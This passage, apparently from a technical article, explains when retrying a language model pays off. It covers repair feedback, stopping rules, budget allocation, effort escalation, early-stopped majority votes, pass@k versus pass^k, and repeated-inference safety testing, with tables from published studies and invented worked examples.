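Better feedback can make repair clearly better than independent attempts. When Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model explain what had gone wrong, repair beat both independent attempts and ordinary repair at every budget. This was true for Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and for GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4. Explanations from human programmers raised the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. In these cases the models were weak at diagnosing faults,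 since they could fix faults that someone else had found. Using a stronger model or a programmer adds to the cost.

The form of an error message matters for the same reason. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn's software rewrites raw error output as a short explanation before passing it to the model. Without this step, the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 9% on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP, where the output of a failed test often shows only that it failed. The rate fell by 4% on BigCodeBench, whose tests have descriptive names and messages. This suggests that even a small model can use feedback if it is detailed enough, although the experiment did not include independent retries.

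The largest gains come from Lee and colleagues' second experiment, in which the model learned after each answer which checklist items it had missed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
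| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Larger models generally made better use of the feedback. Lee and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters exceeded 90%, but in their results only DeepSeek-R1 did.

This feedback is unusually informative because it reveals part of the marking scheme. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the assessment criteria but no instructions on how to meet them, its second answers passed 70.7% of the time, compared with 30.7% without the criteria. Much of the gain therefore came from the criteria themselves. When the models were given only half of the checklist, they fixed those items but still did poorly on the rest. Lee and colleagues did not test independent retries with the checklist added to the original question, which might have worked equally well.

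Evidence from agents that work with images is weaker. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, Dixit (2026) had an agent carry out instructions such as blurring the smallest object in a photograph. A second model checked each result and explained any failure. Success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 79% by the fifth, but Dixit did not compare this with independent retries. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Dixit reports that the agent repaired 25% to 33% of its failures, which would have raised success to only 72% to 75%. After a failure, the agent often reworded its previous plan without changing the substance, much as Verma's models copied their programs.

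A user can often keep the information from a conversation and drop the failed answer. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that the instructions for the sentence-writing task helped more in the first prompt than in later feedback. The traveller could likewise start a new conversation and add to the request that an arrival on 14 March should give 11 June. The model would then have the one fact established in the old conversation, without the wrong formula to copy.

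## Deciding when to stop

Whether a user starts over or stays in the same conversation, each further attempt costs money and time. With a reliable checker, the user can decide whether to make another attempt from three numbers: the value of a success (*V*), the cost of making and checking one attempt (*c*), and the next-attempt chance after *n* failures (*q*ₙ). One more attempt brings in *q*ₙ*V* on average, so it is worth making as long as

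*q*ₙ*V* > *c*

Money already spent on failed attempts does not appear in the rule. Past failures matter only because they lower *q*ₙ.

A user who knew a problem's single-attempt success rate, *p*, would either keep trying until an attempt succeeded or never start, because failures would not change the next attempt's chance of success. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that with a perfect checker, independent attempts and no limit on retries, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If *p* is 0.05 and an attempt costs $0.40, a success takes 20 attempts and costs $8 on average. For someone who values a success at $10, another attempt is worthwhile even after 50 failures. If *p* is 0.03, a success costs $13.33 on average, and even the first attempt is not worthwhile. However, users rarely know *p*, and each failure is evidence that it is low.

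### Why looking one attempt ahead is enough

When retries are independent, a series of attempts can't be worthwhile if its first attempt alone isn't, so the rule can be based on the next attempt alone. The expected gain from a plan to make several more attempts is a sum with one term for each attempt. Each term is the chance that the plan reaches that attempt, multiplied by *qV* − *c* at that point. If *qV* − *c* isn't positive for the next attempt and *q* only falls after that, none of the terms is positive, so the plan has no expected gain.

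*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves a general version of this result for problems with a fixed last step. The condition, which goes back to Chow and Robbins in 1961, is that once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it keeps favouring stopping whatever happens next. In the chapter's example of a problem without this property, the reward for stopping is 1 now, 0 after one step and 2 after two steps, so someone who looks only one step ahead stops at once and misses the reward of 2.

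Follow-up retries can break the condition, because a failed retry may produce the error message that makes the next one succeed. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) still uses the one-step gain as its target for repair loops. It defines this gain as the expected change in whether the answer is truly correct, and the loop should end when the gain is no more than a chosen minimum. The checker's pass rate would be a poor substitute, because it can keep rising while the share of truly correct answers falls.

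### A worked example

Suppose success rates across problems follow a Beta distribution with *a* = *b* = 0.5, so many problems are very easy, many are very hard, and the average success rate is 50%. After *n* failures on a problem, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.5/(1 + *n*). If a success is worth $10 and an attempt costs $0.40, another attempt is worthwhile only when that chance is above 4%.

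| Failures so far | Next-attempt chance | Average value of the next attempt | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 | $4.60 |
| 1 | 25% | $2.50 | $2.10 |
| 5 | 8.3% | $0.83 | $0.43 |
| 11 | 4.2% | $0.42 | $0.02 |
| 12 | 3.8% | $0.38 | −$0.02 |

The twelfth attempt is the last one worth making, and only barely, so the user should stop after 12 failures. Most problems are solved before then. The next table shows the average result per problem for different limits on the number of attempts, when the user stops at the first success.

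| Limit on attempts | Problems solved | Average attempts | Average cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 | $0.40 | $4.60 |
| 6 | 77.4% | 2.71 | $1.08 | $6.66 |
| 12 | 83.9% | 3.87 | $1.55 | $6.84 |
| 24 | 88.5% | 5.50 | $2.20 | $6.65 |
| 100 | 94.4% | 11.27 | $4.51 | $4.93 |

Setting the limit on attempts at half or double the best value loses less than $0.20 per problem, so a rough estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed is good enough. Stopping after one attempt or continuing to 100 loses about $2 per problem.

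For any Beta distribution, the user should stop once *n* reaches *aV*/*c* − *a* − *b*. In the example, the limit is 12 attempts at $0.40 each, six at $0.80 and one at $4. At $0.20 the limit is 24, and a 25th attempt would exactly break even.

The spread of difficulty matters just as much. All the spreads below have an average success rate of 50%, and the value and cost are again $10 and $0.40.

| Difficulty spread | Next-attempt chance after one failure | Stop after |
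|---|---|---|
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 0.1 | 8% | 3 failures |
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 0.3 | 19% | 7 failures |
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 25% | 12 failures |
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 1.5 | 38% | 35 failures |
| Every problem at 50% | 50% | Never |

A model's published single-attempt score is therefore not enough to set a limit. A developer with records of similar tasks can skip the Beta distribution and count what share of the tasks that failed *n* times were solved on the next attempt. On the invented test of 100 problems, that share is 4.5% after six failures and 3.6% after seven, so the limit would be seven attempts.

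### One budget for many problems

The rule above assumes the user can always make another attempt. With a fixed budget and a long list of problems, each retry leaves one fewer attempt for the other problems. In the worked example, after three failures, a fourth attempt at the same problem has a 12.5% chance of success, while a first attempt at a new problem has a 50% chance.

Retrying each problem until it is solved ignores this difference. The invented test has ten impossible problems, and someone who worked through the list this way would get stuck at the first of them. If the problems were in random order, that would happen after about eight solved problems on average, and a larger budget would not help. By comparison, a single attempt at every problem solves 45.

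In January 2026, Meir and colleagues proposed a method called Reset-and-Discard. In each round, the model makes one attempt at every problem it hasn't yet solved.

When the supply of problems is unlimited, moving on after every attempt provably solves more problems per attempt than moving on after any larger number, whatever the spread of difficulty. In the worked example, 100 attempts solve 50 problems with a limit of one attempt per problem, about 22 with a limit of 12, and about eight with a limit of 100. If there is no limit and the power-law exponent *a* is below 1, the average number of attempts per solved problem is infinite. The number solved then grows only as the budget to the power of *a*, while under Reset-and-Discard it grows in proportion to the budget.

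To measure the savings on real software faults, Meir and colleagues replayed the 250 agent runs that Brown and colleagues had recorded for each fault in SWE-bench Lite. They excluded faults with inconsistent tests, leaving 266.

| Share of faults solved | Attempts when retrying until solved | Attempts with Reset-and-Discard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 35 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 | 35 |
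| 20% | 13,044 | 536 | 24 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18 |

The savings in dollars were similar, at 18 to 38 times. But these ratios are relative to running an agent 250 times on one fault before looking at the next, which few developers would do. Someone who already gives up after a few attempts would save much less.

The advantage of Reset-and-Discard over retrying each problem until it is solved also shrinks as the budget grows. With an average of one attempt per problem, a small Llama model solved 81% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems using Reset-and-Discard and 34% by retrying until solved. With an average of three attempts, it solved 99.0% and 98.3%. Reset-and-Discard changes only the order of attempts, so it makes no difference when the budget is large enough to take every problem to its stopping point.

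It still helps with an imperfect checker, as long as the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers add up to less than 100%. Wrongly accepted answers reduce its advantage, though, because the other method then stops retrying hard problems it would otherwise have continued with.

### Changing the effort or the model

After a failure, the user can also change something before retrying, such as the effort setting, which in many reasoning models controls how much the model thinks before and between actions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested one such policy on eight models. Each model started at the lowest effort and, if a checker rejected the result, made one independent retry at the highest effort tested.

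This policy raised the success rate of all eight models on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a single attempt at the highest effort. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83.0% to 88.6% at 17.4% lower cost, and Kimi K3 from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. Four of the models cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88% more.

The policy has an advantage in this comparison because it gets two attempts and the alternative gets only one. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test in which every policy allows one retry. They used DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four recorded attempts per task at each effort level. The last column shows the extra cost of starting at high effort per additional task solved.

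| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Cost per extra task from starting high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |
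| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |

For every model, raising the effort after a failure solved more tasks than retrying at low effort. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Luna, which almost never succeeded at low effort, and under five points for GLM-5.2, whose low-effort attempts used a setting named "high".

Starting at high effort again solved more tasks, but the cost of each additional solved task varied greatly between models. If a solved task is worth $10, starting at high effort is worth the cost for Luna and barely worth it for Terra, but not for the other three models. Two high-effort attempts with Luna also solved more tasks than two low-effort attempts with Sol, at a quarter of the cost, so a developer should compare combinations of model and effort rather than choose the model first.

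Starting with the cheaper option makes sense when it offers more success per dollar. Suppose a cheap attempt succeeds half the time and costs $0.40, while an expensive one succeeds 80% of the time and costs $2. The chance that at least one works is the same in either order, but going cheap first costs $0.40 + 0.5 × $2 = $1.40 on average, while going expensive first costs $2 + 0.2 × $0.40 = $2.08. If the cheap attempt succeeded only 5% of the time, the expensive one should go first.

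The computing bill leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found that it made up more than 80% of GPT-5.6 Terra's total cost on Terminal-Bench. Starting at low effort and raising it only after a failure cut Terra's computing bill by 4.8% and its total cost by 19.5%. At that wage, five minutes of waiting costs $2.80. If each $0.40 attempt in the worked example kept the user waiting that long, the user should stop after one failure instead of 12. A user who does other work while waiting can use a lower hourly figure.

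Another option after several failures is to switch to a different model. Meir and colleagues recommend running a small model in rounds and sending only the problems it leaves unsolved to a larger one. On CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of the 52 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had failed four times. Four attempts at all 52 would cost about $805 at GPT-6 Astra's average price, or $47 for each extra task solved. More attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 might have solved some of the 17 too, at about half the price per attempt.

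### Attempts made in parallel

Someone in a hurry can run several attempts at once, but then pays for all of them even if the first one succeeds. In the worked example, the *n*th attempt in a batch is useful only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail. The chance of this is 6.3% for the third attempt and 3.9% for the fourth, so the best batch has three attempts. When the user makes attempts one by one, the limit is 12.

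Larger batches make sense on a user's own computer, where extra attempts can add very little time. As Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) explain in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, the processor has to read all of the model's weights from memory to write each token, and with a single attempt this takes longer than the arithmetic. In a batch, the processor uses each read for all the attempts, so time rises slowly until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For a model with 16-bit weights on Nvidia's H100 chip, they estimate with a simplified calculation that this happens at about 295 simultaneous attempts, although other overheads slow generation much earlier.

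In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote batches of programs for the short Python tasks in MBPP+. Visible tests selected one program from each batch, and hidden tests checked whether it was correct. Four attempts gave 83% of the accuracy gain seen with 50 attempts and took 1.35 times as long as one. Eight attempts gave 93% of the gain and took 1.73 times as long as one.

With eight attempts, the 7B model could also replace the 32B model. The last column shows how many times faster the batch was than a single attempt by the larger model.

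| Tasks | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt | Speed of the 7B batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× |

The smaller model needed less than a quarter of the memory. These timings come from a data-centre chip, and the best batch size depends on the device. On two Apple laptop chips, Galanti and colleagues compared four attempts by a heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model with one attempt by the uncompressed version. The compressed model was slower on the M3 Max but about 1.6 times as fast on the M5 Pro. A server busy with other users' requests also has less spare capacity for retries.

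### Ending a vote early

Without a checker, a user who relies on a majority vote can't stop at the first success, but can stop once more attempts are unlikely to change the winner. The safest rule is to stop only when the remaining attempts can't change the winner. For example, if the user plans to collect 40 answers and the leading answer is 15 votes ahead with ten to go, no other answer can catch up. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to votes among several agents. The rule never changes the result, but it requires at least 21 of the 40 answers, even if they all agree.

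Accepting a small risk saves many more attempts. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early rule of this kind. After each attempt, the rule compares the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, with those for the runner-up, *v*₂, and ignores the rest. If every split between the two was equally likely at the start, the leader's true share of their combined votes follows a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. Voting stops once there is more than a 95% probability that this share is above one half. Four identical answers in a row are enough, since the probability is then 1 − 1/2⁵, or about 97%. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six, and if it has two, the leader needs eight.

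Across 17 sets of problems and three models, the rule used on average 3.3 times fewer answers than a fixed limit (40 for most tasks), and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5 needed ten answers on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22 because its answers agreed less often.

The 2023 rule treats every question as if nothing were known about the model's usual level of agreement. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use the answer patterns from earlier questions to stop sooner. With only two possible answers and a known probability *p*₁ for the more likely one, the best rule depends only on the size of the lead. For an error rate of *δ*, voting should end when the lead reaches

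ln[(1 − *δ*)/*δ*] / ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)]

rounded up. With *δ* = 0.05, that is a lead of two votes if *p*₁ is 0.9, four if it is 0.7 and eight if it is 0.6. A score of 4–0 is then exactly as convincing as 14–10. With more possible answers the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, but they prove that counting the top two answers and lumping the rest together is just as efficient when the required confidence is very high.

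The comparison of the two rules used CommonSenseQA and a required confidence of 99%. The new rule had learned its answer patterns from other questions in that dataset.

| Model | Answers used, 2023 rule | Answers used, 2026 rule | Accuracy, 2023 rule | Accuracy, 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.04 | 6.23 | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 5.13 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.03 | 9.10 | 90.0% | 89.3% |

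The savings of 22% to 32% are modest because the older rule had already removed most of the waste. At 95% confidence, the new rule stopped after a single answer for Qwen and GPT-4o mini because these models gave their most common answer at least 95% of the time. In a field with no earlier questions to learn from, the method falls back on the 2023 rule.

If the answers stay divided, a program can also stop the vote and pass the question to a person or a different model. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to an early-stopping rule. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model using the rule needed 22.3% fewer answers than with a fixed eight per question, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. The rule's guarantees cover only the most common answer, which may be wrong.

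## How many attempts a test should allow and report

A tester has to choose the number of attempts and the scoring rule before the test starts, whereas a user can decide after each failure whether to try again. On the invented test of 100 problems, the same model scores 45% with one attempt at each problem, 71% if at least one of eight attempts has to succeed, and 17% if all eight do.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
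|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 64.3% | 26.5% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 17.2% |
| 16 | 75.4% | 7.4% |

The single-attempt score suits ordinary use, where someone asks once and relies on the answer. Pass@k suits a user who has a checker and will make *k* attempts. It also suits safety tests, because someone trying to get past a model's safeguards can keep retrying and needs only one success. Pass^k suits work that runs unattended, such as the travel website in the earlier example. The value of *k* should be close to the number of attempts people really make, so pass@1,000 is of little use to someone who gives up after five.

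The choice of measure can change which model comes first. On the security tasks in CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra both with one attempt and when one success in four attempts is enough. When all four attempts must succeed, GPT-6 Astra leads by 55.2% to 52.8%. That lead is only six tasks and could be due to chance, but readers couldn't learn of it from the first two results.

### When every attempt has to succeed

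Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k to measure how consistently customer service agents do their work. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all succeed with probability *p*ᵏ, and pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over the problems. When a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a problem, the estimate for that problem is

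C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

This is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes, while the pass@k estimator is the share that contain at least one. With eight successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, it is 56/120, or 0.467. With fewer than *k* successes, it is 0.

Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.512 instead. This estimate is too high on average, for the same reason that the similar shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low.

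In τ-bench, an agent chats with a customer played by GPT-4, looks things up in a shop's or an airline's database, and must follow the company's rules. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever option saves more money. An attempt passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required facts, which in this task are two sums of money. The customer makes the same request in each attempt but words it differently.

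GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on about 61% of the 115 shop tasks with one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. The model must have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A wide spread in difficulty raises pass^k and lowers pass@k because further attempts at a problem tend to repeat the first result.

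*τ-bench* has since gone through several versions. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts it to Southeast Asian languages, uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks and divides pass^k by the single-attempt score. The result is the chance that, if one attempt at a random task succeeds, *k* − 1 more attempts at that task would all succeed. For GPT-4o's original shop results, this chance is about 0.41. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also recommends τ-bench for measuring consistency, partly because errors can build up over a long conversation. But τ-bench's automatic check can miss failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules and can still pass.

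Current models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four related questions. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and all five scored 100% on the families when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their average score was 85.8%.

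Some drop is bound to appear, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 88.5% of the time. The consistency score is useful because it makes a small failure rate visible. Some models did far worse than this example, and the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

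### Rare failures over many uses

The same arithmetic applies to failures that are too rare to notice in a normal test. If a model fails in 0.1% of uses, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In a million uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000. The failure rate has to be about 0.001% for a 99% chance of no failures in 1,000 uses.

Ruling out rare failures takes many attempts. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures.

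An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread among users. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do. Someone who sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 63% chance of at least one failure. But someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of any failure, and in that case every answer fails. If instead every prompt fails 0.1% of the time, both users have a 63% chance of at least one failure. A test can distinguish these two situations only by trying the same prompts repeatedly.

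Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts that a safe model should handle carefully, first with three attempts at each prompt and then with 100, both at temperature zero. With three attempts, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, and several models had no failures on most prompts. With 100 attempts, every model failed at least once on more prompts.

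That second result was expected, because extra attempts can only reveal more failures. A prompt that fails 3% of the time has a 91% chance of passing all three of three attempts and a 5% chance of passing all 100 of 100. The measured failure rates are more informative, and they depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
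| Also answers where the model should have refused | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Broadwater multiplies such rates by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. For harmful answers, this gives 5,361 per 100,000 uses for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS. These figures apply only to prompts like the ones tested, so multiplying them by a service's total traffic would greatly exaggerate the number of harmful answers. Broadwater also found that the estimates changed little after 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That is enough to estimate failure rates of several percent, but a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance of showing no failure in 50 attempts.

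A developer may have to plan for far more uses than any test can cover. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that scale from a small test. They gave each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, and each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

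1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A few queries with unusually high failure probabilities often account for most of this risk, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls roughly as a power law as the number of queries grows. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in a million answers and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The negative logarithm (to base 10) has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it drops by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 fails about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

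The method fits this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends it. In forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the single worst query, over a range of test sizes, the prediction was that close 72% of the time, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that only recorded no failures would give no estimate. The forecast depends heavily on which ten queries rank as riskiest, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Like any extrapolation, it may also fail beyond the range of the data.

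### Longer runs and more submissions

Tests of agents usually limit the length of each run as well as the number of runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied both limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Adding earlier results from two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models.

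A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Each submission after the first was a follow-up retry, and each new run was an independent retry. In five runs per task, each model was told only that its answer had been saved. In five others, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, what it scored. These runs ended at the first fully correct answer. When a conversation grew long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. Another model ended the run if at least three submissions were essentially the same.

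The next table shows what longer runs added, averaged over the six models. The limits count all the tokens a model read and wrote in one run.

| Test | Tasks | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
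| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

These gains depend heavily on the starting point. AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests from an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same tests because it starts from the most generous limits in common use. The starting point may be too low for the two question-and-answer tests, because their published limits count only the tokens a model writes, while the study also counts those it reads. That would exaggerate the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

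Longer runs also allow more submissions, so part of the gain in that table comes from retrying. So McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much the score rose from the first submission to the last. These gains overlap with the earlier ones and can't be added to them.

| Test | Points gained without feedback | Points gained with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
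|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |

On three of the five tests, nearly all the benefit came within three or four submissions. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps partly because its answers are short. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by elimination, but a model that learns its answer is wrong can still try other plausible answers.

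A user would not get the full gains measured without feedback, because a run counted as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct solution once they had one.

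McFadyen and colleagues then compared one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the token limit. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |

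Independent runs helped most where a single answer was short. On the other three tests, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the highest limits, because a run that is too short can't finish the task. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run.

This comparison gives the long run and the ten fresh starts the same limit, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. Long runs often stopped early because the model kept repeating its answer. Without feedback, repetition ended 92% to 100% of the runs on every test except Terminal-Bench, where it ended 66%. Ten fresh starts avoid that problem, much as clearing the conversation helped some models in the repair experiments.

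The HealthBench gains are also less certain than the others, because the small model that graded the answers gave noisy scores. Among answers on which two stronger graders agreed, it scored 17% too high by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a similar share too low by more than 0.2. A task counted as solved if the best of several scores was above a threshold, and picking the best score favours answers that the grader overrated. So the errors don't cancel out here as they would in an average, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. It accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check, so false passes explain little of the gain there.

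McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if its slope near the highest limit was less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

- On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.
- On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones were still improving at 10 million.
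- On SWE-Bench Pro the results were mixed, although the remaining gains were small.
- On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

The longest runs were in the two cybersecurity tests. In one, a set of 71 short tasks, all ten models that attempted it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and according to AISI, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. For the short cybersecurity tasks, this was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million, so reporting only the first figure would have greatly understated what the models could do.

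### Why more attempts stop sharpening a score

A tester may also repeat a test to make the single-attempt score more precise. Averaging several attempts at each problem does reduce the error, but the benefit soon runs out. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey research to show why. For estimating the average score, *n* attempts at each problem are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent observations, where *r* is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. This is the effective sample size. It can never exceed 1/*r*, however large *n* is.

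Attempts at the same problem are correlated because problems vary in difficulty. If one attempt succeeds, the problem is probably easy and the next attempt will probably succeed too, so the second result adds little information about the model's average. If *s* is the average success rate, then *r* is the variance of *p* across problems divided by *s*(1 − *s*). *r* is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never.

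Bay and Yearick estimate *r* at 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the model and test, using Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per problem. By the formula, 10,000 attempts at a problem are equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.5 independent observations. Treating all the attempts as independent would make a score's margin of error about 11 times too small with *r* = 0.5 and 256 attempts per problem.

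On the invented test, *r* is 0.58. The third column below gives the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) when the 100 problems are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones. The last column gives the standard error when the score describes only these 100 problems.

| Attempts per problem | Effective sample size per problem | Error for the larger pool, in points | Error for these 100 problems, in points |
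|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

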